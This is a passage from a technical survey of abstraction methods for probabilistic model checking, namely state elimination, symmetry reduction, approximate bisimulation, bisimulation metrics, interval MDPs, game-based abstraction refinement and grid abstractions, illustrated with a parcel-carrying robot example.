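The robot's ledge meets these requirements. After its elimination, the robot has to decide in the corridor what it would do on the ledge:

| In the corridor | On the ledge | Corridor next | Pit next | Dock next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| fast | careful | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| careful | fast | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| careful | careful | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

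If the robot is always careful, its risk is 0.02 / (1 − 0.58) = 1/21, and if it always goes fast, its risk is 0.12. These are the same minimal and maximal risks as before. The model now has three states instead of four, but the number of transitions out of the corridor and the ledge has risen from nine to eleven.

In tests on ten models with Storm, the method reduced the number of states by 28–84%, the number of transitions by 1–83% and the total time by 39–91%. Applying the method took less than a second for each model. The largest reduction was for a program that simulates five dice with coin tosses. A job scheduler lost 28% of its states but only 1% of its transitions. The reductions may be smaller for other models, because the ones chosen for these tests have a lot of control flow. In the worst case, the number of rules grows exponentially, so the implementation skips locations whose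 elimination seems likely to add too many rules.

Elimination and bisimulation find different kinds of redundancy, as the number of states left in two of the models shows:

| Model | Original | Bisimulation | Elimination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error-tolerant circuit | 4 million | 3.21 million | 816,000 | 678,000 |
| Balancing a pole | 3.16 million | 4,060 | 1.72 million | 1,200 |

Using both methods together gave the smallest model of the circuit, but checking took 8.2 seconds in total, compared with 5.6 seconds for elimination alone.

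Control-state elimination preserves minimal and maximal reachability probabilities, and expected rewards up to the target if the rewards along each shortened path are added. It does not preserve the number of steps or the labels of eliminated locations. Once the ledge is eliminated, for example, an engineer can't check the rule that the robot must never step onto the ledge twice. Forming the product of the model and the rule's automaton before elimination would avoid this, because the automaton records each visit. The paper leaves LTL specifications to future work.

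### Interchangeable components

If an environment contains several identical components, it often doesn't matter which of them is where. Two ghosts that follow the same rules pose the same danger to Pac-Man if they swap places. In general, a permutation π of the components is a symmetry if

P(π(s), a, π(t)) = P(s, a, t)

for all states s and t and every action a, and if s and π(s) always have the same label and enabled actions. States that symmetries turn into one another form a block. Applying π only rearranges the states within each block, so s and π(s) have equal block probabilities. This reduction is therefore a safety abstraction and preserves all the properties that such abstractions preserve.

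Ten copies of the four-state robot have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states. If they all follow the same command at each step and the system is unsafe whenever any of them is in the pit, only the number of robots in each position matters, so the reduced model has 286 states, one for each way to divide ten robots among four positions. If each robot receives its own command, swapping two robots also requires swapping their commands, so the reduced model needs translated actions like those in Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms.

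The specification must have the same symmetry. For programs without probabilities, *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) describes a reduction that uses only symmetries shared by the model and the formula. The rule "robot 1 never falls" treats one robot differently, so an engineer would track that robot separately and count how many of the other nine are in each state, which gives 880 states. If the robots don't affect one another, projecting onto robot 1 leaves only four states.

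Baier, Daum and colleagues (2012), in *Chiefly Symmetric*, used this combination of tracking and counting for processes that compete for a lock in an operating system. Their model was a Markov chain, and they wanted long-run probabilities, such as the chance of getting the lock without waiting, rather than accident risks. With five processes, the number of states fell from 198,808,720 to 8,606,543, a factor of about 23. The maximum for four interchangeable processes is 24, because n components can have up to n! symmetries (*Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries*, 2010).

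PRISM has symmetry reduction built in, but it didn't work because the program for the lock referred to the processes by number. Baier and colleagues therefore reformulated the model and later wrote a tool to generate the reduced version directly. The number of states rose to 387 million with eight processes but was only 1.6 million with 10,000 processes, presumably because most of the 10,000 were waiting for the lock.

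The reduced model counts components without identifying them, so it can show that a robot has fallen but not which one. The components must also be interchangeable. If one robot has worn tyres and slips more often, the engineer has to track it separately.

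## How much error follows from merging similar states

Suppose an engineer working on the laden variant merges the two ledge states and uses the unladen robot's fall probability of 0.2 for both, although the laden robot's is 0.3. This gives the four-state model again, with its minimal risk of 1/21 (about 0.048) in the corridor. At p = 0.05, "always careful" counts as a safe policy in this model.

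The certificate is wrong. A laden robot that is always careful has a risk of 3/43 (about 0.070) in the corridor and 15/43 (about 0.349) on the ledge. The robot starts without a parcel, and its risk x satisfies

x = 0.35x + 0.15 × 3/43 + 0.07 × (0.2 + 0.8x) + 0.03 × 15/43,

which gives x ≈ 0.0588. Going fast anywhere would only raise the risk, so no policy meets the threshold. An error of 0.1 in one transition probability has become an error of 0.011 in the risk. To use such a merge safely, the engineer needs a way to get from the first number to a bound on the second.

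### A tolerance for each step

Approximate bisimulation relaxes the condition on block probabilities by a tolerance ε. Take a relation R between states in which every state is related to itself and the order of the two states doesn't matter. For a set A of states, let R(A) be the set of all states related to some member of A. Then R is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states s and t have equal labels, equal enabled actions and

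P(s, a, A) ≤ P(t, a, R(A)) + ε for every enabled action a and every set A.

Spork and colleagues give this definition for Markov chains, where there is no action to choose, and credit it to Desharnais and colleagues. They also prove that it is equivalent to a condition that is easier to work with. For any two related states, there must be a way to choose their next states jointly, keeping each state's own transition probabilities, so that the next states are again related with probability at least 1 − ε. Such a joint choice is called a coupling.

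In the laden variant, we relate states that have the same position. When both robots are careful on the ledge, we can couple their steps so that both fall with probability 0.2, both return to the corridor with probability 0.7, and the laden robot falls while the unladen one returns with probability 0.1. Every other step matches exactly, so ε = 0.1.

Let eₙ be the largest difference between two related states in their minimal risk of an accident within n steps. Related states have equal labels, so e₀ = 0. For n + 1 steps, let s copy the best action of t. With probability at least 1 − ε the next states are related and their risks differ by at most eₙ. Otherwise the risks differ by at most 1. Therefore

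eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ε)eₙ + ε, which gives eₙ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The same argument works for maximal risk. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the bound for any property of a Markov chain's labels in the first n steps.

With ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the bound is 0.65. The robot's true minimal risk within ten steps is 0.058, and the wrong model gives 0.047, so the actual error is 0.011. The bound is nearly 60 times the actual error because it allows for a mismatch at every step, and for each mismatch to switch the outcome between certain safety and a certain accident.

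### Why the tolerance alone can't bound the error forever

Some models reach this bound. Suppose a robot never leaves its charging pad, so its risk is 0. A second pad is the same except that the robot slips into the pit with probability ε at each step. The two pads are ε-bisimilar. On the second, the risk within n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals the bound. Over an unlimited run, the risk is 1 for any ε > 0.

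So no error bound below 1 that depends only on ε can hold for an infinite horizon. Spork and colleagues give a similar example in which three states are pairwise ε-bisimilar but reach the same goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1.

One remedy is to give a separate label to all states that can never reach the pit, which an analysis of the transition graph can find. The two pads then have different labels and are no longer related. With this label in place, a result that Spork and colleagues take from Haesaert and colleagues covers unlimited runs of a Markov chain: the probabilities of reaching the goal from two ε-bisimilar states differ by at most

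ε × the expected number of steps until the run reaches the goal or can no longer reach it.

A robot that is always careful in the four-state model reaches the pit or the dock after 2.62 steps on average, so the bound is 0.26. This is tighter than 0.65 and holds without a time limit.

Even this bound can be large if the run takes many steps to end, and the error can be just as large. Suppose a machine stops with probability 0.02 per step, and half of all stops are accidents. Its accident risk is 0.5, and it runs for 50 steps on average. Shifting a probability of 0.005 per step from accidents to safe stops lowers the risk to 0.25, a change of 0.005 × 50. Spork and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that the bound is best possible.

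### Counting visits to the misdescribed state

The parcel robot is a milder case, because the model is wrong only on the ledge and only when the robot is laden. A sharper calculation counts how often that happens. Fix a policy, let f(s) be the risk that the abstract model assigns to the block of s, and let r(s) be the true risk. The abstract model's error in a single step from s is

b(s) = Σ_t P(s, t) f(t) − f(s),

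where P(s, t) is the true transition probability under the policy. Since r(s) = Σ_t P(s, t) r(t), the total error satisfies

r(s) − f(s) = b(s) + Σ_t P(s, t) (r(t) − f(t)).

The total error in s is thus the one-step error there plus the expected total error in the next state. Applying this equation again and again collects b(s) once for every visit to s. If the run eventually ends in states whose risk is correct, such as the pit and the dock, the total error at the start is the sum over all states of

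expected visits to s × b(s).

In the laden variant, b is zero everywhere except on the ledge with a parcel. There the abstract model moves a probability of 0.1 from the pit, which has risk 1, to the corridor, to which it assigns risk 1/21. Under "always careful", the robot visits this state 0.117 times on average. The error is therefore

0.117 × 0.1 × (1 − 1/21) = 0.117 × 0.1 × 20/21 ≈ 0.011.

This is the exact error, not a bound. The visits are the real robot's, and the risks of the two destinations come from the abstract model.

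The formula also gives the sign of the error. If the engineer had used the laden robot's fall probability of 0.3 for both ledge states, the abstract risk would have been 0.070, or 0.011 too high. The model would then have correctly classified "always careful" as unsafe at p = 0.05.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel. With a compromise of 0.25, the abstract risk is 0.05882, compared with a true value of 0.05881. The model underestimates the danger on the ledge with a parcel and overestimates it without one, but the robot happens to visit both states almost equally often. For a robot that starts with a parcel, the compromise still underestimates the risk by 0.011.

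### Other approximate bisimulations

ε-bisimulation doesn't directly provide blocks, because it isn't transitive. Spork and colleagues describe a chain of states s₀, …, sₙ in which sᵢ moves to a certain labelled state with probability i/n. Neighbours are related with a tolerance of 1/n, yet s₀ never makes this move and sₙ always does. If an engineer merged each state with its neighbour, all of them would end up in one block.

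The paper therefore compares ε-bisimulation with several alternatives:

| Relation | What may differ | Bound on the difference in unlimited reachability | Cost of deciding whether two states or models are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | Each step, by ε | ε × expected steps | At most proportional to n⁷ for n states |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation | The same, but the relation must form blocks | The same | NP-complete |
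| ε-perturbed bisimulation | Small changes to the probabilities must make the match exact | The same | NP-complete |
| Branching ε-bisimulation | The probabilities of where the run goes when it leaves its block, by ε | ε × expected changes of block | NP-complete |
| Weak ε-bisimulation | The probabilities of where the run goes when its label changes, by ε | ε × expected changes of label | Open |

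No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases. Partition refinement has no direct counterpart here either, since there may be no single largest transitive ε-bisimulation. If s is close to t and t is close to u, but s isn't close to u, then t can be merged with s or u but not both. However, checking a proposed partition takes only polynomial time, so an engineer who suspects that the parcel hardly matters can test that merge without searching for the best one.

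An ε-perturbed bisimulation allows the absolute changes to each state's transition probabilities to add up to at most ε. The compromise of 0.25 has ε = 0.1, since each ledge state's probabilities of falling and returning both change by 0.05. In the resulting quotient, each state matches its block to within ε/2, which here is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

The branching and weak relations ignore time spent waiting inside a block or under one label, but this doesn't necessarily improve the bound. The machine that takes an average of 50 steps to stop changes block only once, so the tolerance for that change has to cover the whole difference in where the machine stops, which is 0.25, and the number of changes times the tolerance is the same product as before.

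Two other relations in the paper give weaker guarantees. One limits the differences only for a fixed number of steps. The other compares only the probabilities of entering sets that contain every state related to any of their members. A chain of states, each slightly different from the next, can then count as a single set, and Spork and colleagues show that the relation can therefore relate two states that behave completely differently.

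### When time is continuous

In a continuous-time Markov chain, the system stays in each state for a random time before it moves. A state's exit rate is the average number of departures per unit of time spent there. In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) use two tolerances, ε for differences in transition probabilities and δ for differences in the natural logarithms of exit rates. Because δ uses logarithms, it limits the ratio between two exit rates, so a tolerance of 10% allows the same proportional difference for slow states as for fast ones.

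Older definitions used one tolerance for the product of exit rate and transition probability. In an example from the paper, two chains behave almost identically, with one probability changing from 1/2 to 11/21, but relating them requires a tolerance of 1. The same tolerance also relates chains in which the probability of moving to the goal drops from 1/2 to 1/21.

If q is the highest exit rate in the chain, the probabilities of reaching the goal by time t differ by at most

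1 − exp(−qt(e^δ(1 + ε) − 1)).

Like the n-step bound, this one tends to 1 as time passes. It is the best possible when δ = 0. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 when qt = 1,000 requires a model precise enough that ε is at most about 0.00001.

If only the rates differ, the bound can be far larger than the actual error. For example, if two components fail at rates of 1 and 1.1 per year, the bound after ten years is 0.67, but both have almost certainly failed by then, and their failure probabilities differ by less than 0.00003. The paper derives better bounds for this case. Computing the relation still takes time proportional to n⁷ in the worst case.

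### Distances between states

With a tolerance, somebody has to choose ε in advance. A bisimulation metric instead gives each pair of states a distance, which is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. Desharnais and colleagues introduced such a distance for labelled Markov chains, and Kiefer and Tang define it as the smallest solution of

d(s, t) = 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise the minimum over all couplings of the expected distance between the next states.

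The probabilistic bisimilarity distance is the lowest probability, over all ways of coordinating two runs, that the runs ever show different labels at the same moment (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*). It therefore bounds the difference in risk even without a time limit. Under "always careful", the distance between the real robot's start and the corridor of the wrong four-state model is 0.0117. The true error is 0.0112, so this bound is much tighter than those based on ε. The distance can be computed in polynomial time for a finite Markov chain, but this requires both complete models and a comparison of pairs of states.

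A tiny change in the transition probabilities can also make the distance jump. Two pads that the robot never leaves have distance 0, but if the robot can slip from one of them with any positive probability, the distance becomes 1. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which two pairs of states both have distance 0.05, and after a tiny change one distance rises slightly while the other jumps to 1. For bisimilar states, *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter equivalence that rules out such jumps. The 2026 paper proves that the distance between s and t is free of jumps exactly when some coupling brings the two runs into the very same state with probability 1 − d(s, t), and it gives a polynomial-time test for this condition.

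The original parcel robot fails this test if it is always careful. A laden and an unladen robot may end up in different dock states, and their runs then never meet again. If one of these docks had a small chance of tipping the robot into the pit, the distance between the two corridor states would jump. An engineer who is certain that the dock is the same place with or without a parcel can model it as one state, and do the same for the pit. All coordinated runs then end in the same state, and the distance no longer jumps. The risk itself would still jump if the single dock turned out to have a small chance of tipping the robot into the pit.

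For MDPs, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup defined a metric based on rewards:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) ),

where W(s, t, a) is the lowest expected distance between the next states over all couplings. It bounds the difference between the highest discounted rewards that an agent can obtain from the two states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, extend the approach to continuous states, and note that for finite models they could compute the metrics to any chosen accuracy. Each round of the standard method needs a minimum over couplings for every pair of states and every action, which is expensive for large models.

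*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts it as an advantage that bisimilar states stay close when their parameters change slightly. This stability comes from discounting, so it can mislead when the states are compared for accident risk. Suppose a fall has reward 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the leaky pad has a slip probability of 0.001 at each step. The distance between the leaky pad and the safe pad is then about 0.01, although the undiscounted probability of eventually falling is 1 on the leaky pad and 0 on the safe one.

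Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, remove the discount. With γ = 1 the equation can have infinitely many solutions, so they define the distance as the value of a game. One player picks an action in s or t to expose a difference in reward, and the other responds with a matching action and a coupling. The game's value is the smallest solution, and it bounds differences in total reward. If the only reward is 1 for the first fall, it therefore bounds differences in risk.

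The value may be infinite. It is finite if any two states, under the same action, have some chance of moving to a common state. The robot example doesn't meet this condition, because the pit and the dock lead only to themselves, but its distances may still be finite. Zurek and colleagues compared two ways of computing the discounted metrics on ten random MDPs. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves the players' choices, converged much faster than the standard method.

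Kiefer and Tang study a different problem, which is finding policies that make the distance small. They study it for computer security, where an observer shouldn't be able to tell which secret a program started with. Deciding whether some memoryless policy brings the distance below a given number is NP-hard, and the same problem is undecidable for policies with memory.

### Certifying a threshold despite the error

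If the error is at most e, an engineer can certify that the original model's risk is at most p by proving that the abstract model's risk is at most p − e. For p = 0.05 and e = 0.011, the abstract risk must be at most 0.039. It is 0.048, so the engineer would no longer issue the wrong certificate described at the start of this section.

The exact visit count requires the original model, and an engineer who can examine all of its states could check a lifted bound instead. The quotient can provide a cruder count. If the real robot and the four-state model run together, coordinated as well as possible, they can separate only when both are on the ledge, with probability at most 0.1 per visit. The four-state model visits the ledge 0.238 times on average if the robot is always careful, so the error is at most 0.0238. In general, the error is at most the sum over all blocks of the expected visits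 to each block times that block's tolerance.

The choice of bound determines which thresholds the engineer can certify for "always careful":

| Error bound | Size | Lowest threshold it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls within ten steps only | 0.651 | 0.70 |
| ε × expected steps | 0.262 | 0.31 |
| ε × expected ledge visits in the quotient | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| Exact visit formula | 0.011 | 0.059 |

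These figures are enough to show that some policy is safe, since only the chosen policy's visits matter. Showing that every policy is safe requires the largest expected number of visits over all policies. For the ledge this is 0.395, so the maximal risk is at most 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. The certificate therefore fails at p = 0.15, although the true maximal risk is 0.12. If some policy could return to a misdescribed block forever, the expected number of visits would be infinite and this method would give no bound.

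## Abstract models that overestimate risk

An engineer who merges the laden and the unladen robot on the ledge can record a range of fall probabilities instead of choosing one and bounding the error afterwards. In the abstract model, a careful step leads to the pit with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and an imaginary adversary chooses the number, trying to make the robot fall. The adversary can imitate anything the real robot might do, so the risk under its worst choices is never lower than the real risk. This model is an overestimating abstraction. It never leads the engineer to certify a threshold that the robot can't meet, although an estimate that is too high may prevent the engineer from certifying an achievable one.

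### Robust MDPs and the worst-case risk

A robust MDP has the states, actions and labels of an ordinary MDP, but each pair of a state s and an action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' paper on robust shielding, an adversary sees the whole history and picks one distribution from the set at each step. A policy meets a specification only if it does so against every adversary.

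In an interval MDP, each possible next state has an interval of probabilities, and the adversary may choose any distribution whose probabilities all lie in their intervals. The intervals may come from merging states, as here, or from sampling an environment whose transition probabilities are unknown.

A map that merges only states with equal labels and equal enabled actions defines a robust MDP whose abstract states are the blocks. For each block B and enabled action a, the set 𝒫(B, a) contains one distribution for each state in B, giving the probabilities of moving to each block under a. If the map is a safety abstraction, these distributions are identical, so each set has a single element and the robust MDP is the quotient. Otherwise, at least one set contains several different distributions.

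The worst-case minimal risk V is 1 on unsafe blocks. Elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

V(B) = min over a of max over μ in 𝒫(B, a) of Σ_C μ(C) V(C),

where C runs over all blocks. For the laden variant, with x for the corridor and y for the ledge, this gives

x = min(0.3y, 0.5x + 0.1y) and y = min(0.4, max over q of (q + (1 − q)x)), with q between 0.2 and 0.3.

Falling is worse than returning to the corridor, so the adversary always picks q = 0.3. The robot's best response is to be careful everywhere, which gives x = 3/43 (about 0.070) and y = 15/43 (about 0.349). If a benevolent player chose q instead, it would pick q = 0.2, giving x = 1/21 (about 0.048). The true minimal risk of 0.059 lies between these two values of x.

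### Why the worst-case value is an upper bound

Give each original state the value of its block, f(s) = V(α(s)). If s isn't unsafe, then

f(s) = min_a max_μ Σ_C μ(C) V(C) ≥ min_a Σ_C P(s, a, C) V(C) = min_a Σ_t P(s, a, t) f(t).

The inequality holds because the block probabilities of s are among the distributions that the adversary could have picked. The last step groups the next states by block. So f is an inductive bound on the original model, which means it is never below the true minimal risk. The argument also shows that the policy of taking the minimising action in each block has a risk of at most V. An agent following this policy only needs to observe which block it is in.

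The proof works for any function that equals 1 on unsafe blocks and, on every other block, is at least its worst-case expected value after the best action, not only for the exact solution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define an inductive bound for a robust MDP this way. For the robot, 0.07 in the corridor and 0.35 on the ledge meet this condition, just as they passed the check on all eight original states, but here the engineer doesn't have to list those states.

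If the player who picks μ also minimises, the abstract model gives a lower bound on minimal risk, because in value iteration from zero the abstract values are at most the original ones in every round and therefore in the limit. If the policy and the adversary both maximise, it gives an upper bound on maximal risk. In the laden variant this upper bound is 0.12, which is exact because going fast is the most dangerous action on the ledge and the parcel doesn't affect its risk. Every policy is therefore safe at p = 0.15. The bound from counting visits to the misdescribed block was 0.16, too high to show this.

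The engineer also needs less information than for an exact count, because the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough without knowing how often the robot finds a parcel. The two bounds on the minimal risk can't be improved without that knowledge, because the minimal risk is exactly 3/43 for a robot that always picks up a parcel in its first step and 1/21 for a robot that never finds one.

### Adversaries with too much freedom

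Intervals can allow distributions that no merged state has. Suppose that an action leads to the pit, the ledge and the dock with probabilities (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) in one state and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) in another, and that their risks are 1, 0.35 and 0. The expected risks are then 0.24 and 0.235. If the engineer merges the states and keeps only the intervals, the adversary starts from the lower ends, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and assigns the remaining 0.3 to the riskiest destinations first. This raises the pit to its upper limit of 0.2 and the ledge to 0.3. The expected risk is now 0.305, well above that of either state. Keeping the two original distributions instead of the intervals would avoid this but require more storage.

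The adversary may also choose differently at each step, while a real robot that has picked up a parcel keeps it. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) distinguishes a static choice, made once at the beginning, from a dynamic one, made again at each step. It uses the dynamic version, which relaxes the static one, because the static problem is often intractable.

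Sometimes the overestimate gives no information about the true risk. If an engineer merges the safe charging pad with the leaky one, the adversary can choose the leaky pad at every step, so the worst-case risk over an unlimited run is 1. This upper bound and the lower bound of 0 are both correct, but the engineer can only improve them by keeping the pads separate.

### Game-based abstraction

In a robust MDP, the agent chooses an action before the adversary chooses which of the merged states the agent was in. This order suits a controller that sees only blocks, but it overestimates the risk for one that sees the original state. In the corridor with a ledge at each end, for example, the robot falls with probability 0.2 if it moves right on the west ledge or left on the east ledge, and with probability 0.4 if it moves the other way. Merging the ledges makes the worst case 0.4 for both actions,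 but a robot that can tell the ledges apart can always choose the action with a fall probability of 0.2.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, reverse the order of the moves. Their abstract model is a stochastic game, in which two players and chance take turns. One player picks a member of the current block. The other stands for the agent and picks one of the distributions available in that member, and chance then picks the next block. If the player who picks the member is an adversary, the value is

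V(B) = max over s in B of min over a in A(s) of Σ_C P(s, a, C) V(C).

The proof above also applies here and gives an even tighter bound. This value is never higher than the robust MDP's, because the agent has more information when it acts. For the two ledges, the risk of a fall in the next step is 0.2.

States in the same block also no longer need the same enabled actions. If the parcel is so bulky that a laden robot on the ledge can only go fast, the agent has fewer options in the game whenever the adversary picks the laden robot. With the four position blocks, the minimal risk in the corridor then lies between 0.048 and 0.08, and its true value is about 0.064 for a robot that starts without a parcel.

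Since each player can either minimise or maximise, the game provides four bounds. For the laden variant they are:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 0.048 (both minimise) | 0.070 (agent minimises, adversary maximises) |
| Maximal risk | 0.12 (agent maximises, other player minimises) | 0.12 (both maximise) |

If a single player made both kinds of choice, the abstraction would provide only the 0.048 and the 0.12. At p = 0.1 the engineer would then know that some policy might be safe, but couldn't prove it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an extreme case where the minimal probability of an event is close to 0 and the maximal probability is close to 1. The game can establish both, whereas a single pair of bounds shows only that the probability under any policy lies between 0 and 1.

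*MeGARA* (2014) uses the same pair of formulas for maximal probabilities in Markov automata, which add random delays to the choices and probabilities of an MDP. It also covers time-bounded properties.

The game can be smaller than the original model, even though one player picks an original state, because the construction only needs to distinguish members of a block that have different sets of distributions over blocks. In the laden variant, the ledge has two such sets and every other block has one, however many parcels the state records.

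The 2006 construction also ignores the names of actions. As with the looser definition of bisimulation, the bound for the two ledges is still correct, but an engineer can't tell from the game whether the agent should go left or right. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps action names in the game so that the engineer can extract a policy, and proves that the bounds remain valid.

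### Splitting blocks where the bounds disagree

At the threshold p = 0.06, the four-block model of the laden variant is inconclusive. The robot can meet the threshold, since its true minimal risk is 0.059, but the model's upper bound is 0.070. The gap between the bounds shows that the abstraction is too coarse for this threshold and suggests where to refine it.

The ledge is the place to start. To get the upper bound, the adversary picks the laden robot there, and to get the lower bound, the other player picks the unladen one. Everywhere else the parcel makes no difference to the position that comes next. Splitting the ledge by parcel raises the lower bound to 0.054 but leaves the upper bound where it was. The corridor block still contains both robots, so the adversary can claim that the robot in the corridor was laden all along and send it to the laden ledge every time. The corridor is now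 the block where the two choices differ, and splitting it as well makes the bounds meet:

| Blocks | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Four: corridor, ledge, pit, dock | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| Five: ledge split by parcel | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Six: corridor split by parcel too | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The amount of refinement needed depends on the threshold p. At p = 0.08, the first model is enough to certify a safe policy. At p = 0.05, the engineer can stop after one split, because a lower bound of 0.054 proves that no policy is safe. Only a threshold very close to the true value, such as 0.06, needs all six blocks, which are the same as those of the smallest exact abstraction. Refinement therefore saves the most work when the threshold is some distance from the true value.

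In *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues automate this loop with two methods for choosing the splits. They report compact yet precise abstractions for a large selection of case studies. Their prototype first built the full MDP in PRISM and then reduced it, so memory still limited the size of the MDPs it could handle. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes a later implementation that extracts the game from the program without building the MDP. Storm can therefore analyse very large and even infinite models if a manageable number of blocks gives tight enough bounds.

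### Shrinking an interval MDP exactly

An interval MDP may itself contain states that behave alike. Suppose the engineer has measured careful steps on the ledge only roughly and uses the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 for both the laden and the unladen robot. The eight-state model then reduces to four blocks with the same worst-case risk of 3/43. The intervals still overestimate the risk, but merging the states doesn't increase the overestimate.

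Hashemi and colleagues define two bisimulations that justify such merges, and describe them as the first for MDPs with uncertain transitions. One applies when the agent and the adversary have the same goal, and the other when they don't. Computing maximal risk is a case of the first kind, because both are assumed to maximize the probability of an accident. Two states are then equivalent if they have the same labels and if their actions, taken together and including random mixtures, can produce the same distributions over the equivalence classes.

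When the agent tries to avoid the accident, some actions become irrelevant. Suppose one ledge offers only a careful step, with a fall probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and another offers both this step and a hurried one, with a fall probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Both steps otherwise return the robot to the corridor. The adversary can choose any fall probability for the hurried step that it can choose for the careful one, and also higher ones, so a cautious agent never gains by hurrying. The competitive bisimulation discards any action whose set of distributions contains the set of another action or of a mixture of others. It then compares the remaining sets and merges the two ledges. The cooperative version keeps them apart because hurrying raises the highest possible fall probability from 0.3 to 0.4.

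Both versions work by partition refinement. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the largest number of states that an uncertain transition can lead to. For the competitive version, it is also exponential in the number of actions. These numbers are small in many models because the same few sources of uncertainty recur throughout. In one of the paper's examples, each of N wireless sensors may lose messages with a probability known only to lie in an interval. The model has 2^N joint states but only N + 1 blocks, because it's enough to count the failed sensors.

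The paper's measurements are for CSMA/CD, the protocol for computers sharing a network cable, with intervals for the probabilities of sending a message and of a collision:

| Computers | Collisions before giving up | States | Blocks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 233 | 120 | 48% |
| 3 | 1 | 4,337 | 1,244 | 71% |
| 3 | 3 | 239,213 | 90,492 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 1,832,005 | 421,570 | 77% |
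| 5 | 1 | 751,905 | 90,538 | 88% |

The model becomes more symmetric as computers are added and less symmetric as more collisions are permitted. These figures come from the cooperative version, which is the right one for checking whether every policy is safe. The paper has no measurements for the competitive version, which an engineer would need to find a safe policy.

### Grids over continuous states

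A satellite's position and velocity are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and usually no finite exact abstraction. A common approach is to lay a rectangular grid over the state space and treat each cell as a block. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), action a leads from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one state in C to a state in C′. This abstraction records which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

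An algorithm can solve the resulting game by starting with all cells that lie entirely within the safe region and repeatedly removing any cell in which every action might lead outside the remaining cells. When no more cells can be removed, each remaining cell has an action that is certain to keep the agent in one of them, so the agent can stay safe forever. The same actions keep the real system safe if it starts in one of these cells. But it may be possible to keep the real system safe even if no cells remain.

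The paper illustrates this with a point that circles an obstacle at the origin. Any path that starts clear of the obstacle stays clear of it. But on a grid with cells of width 1, each cell contains some state whose next position lies in a cell already marked unsafe, so the marking spreads until every cell is unsafe. A finer grid might help, but the number of cells grows quickly.

Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. In polar coordinates, the point moves along a line of constant radius, the edge of the obstacle is a straight line, and no further cells become unsafe after the first marking. Their method finds a cell's successors by mapping the cell back to the original state space, applying the dynamics, mapping the result forward and marking every cell it touches. They prove this is sound for any transformation. If several original states map to the same new state, the method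 considers all of them, which can make the model more pessimistic but never less safe.

They tested the idea on three systems:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and a corrected angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

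The abstraction works so well for the ball because the ball's mechanical energy is constant in free fall. The second coordinate matters too. With energy and height as coordinates, the model doesn't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and every cell becomes unsafe.

The pole had no such constant to exploit. The researchers first ran three rounds of the marking on a 20 by 20 grid, where a complete run would have marked every cell unsafe. They fitted a cubic curve midway between the emerging boundaries and replaced the angular velocity with its distance from that curve. A new grid, also of 400 cells, then worked. They chose grid sizes that produced similar-looking plots, so the savings are approximate. In all three cases, each grid permits something that the other does not.

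The proof assumes that the model includes every possible transition between cells. The implementation finds transitions by sampling states, which is much faster than an analysis with guaranteed results. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues cite 19 minutes for sampling and 41 hours for the guaranteed analysis. But a sample can miss a rare transition, and then the abstract model no longer overestimates the risk. The grid also covers only the moments when the controller acts, which are 0.05 time units apart for the satellite, and not the time between them.

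### An automaton instead of probabilities

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues describe the environment with a deterministic automaton instead of starting from a partition of the states. The automaton reads an action and an observation at each step. The observation is whatever the designer chooses to extract from the state, such as a water level. The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if it accepts every sequence of actions and observations that the MDP can produce. It may accept others, and it contains no probabilities. It can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states or the designer knows the MDP only roughly.

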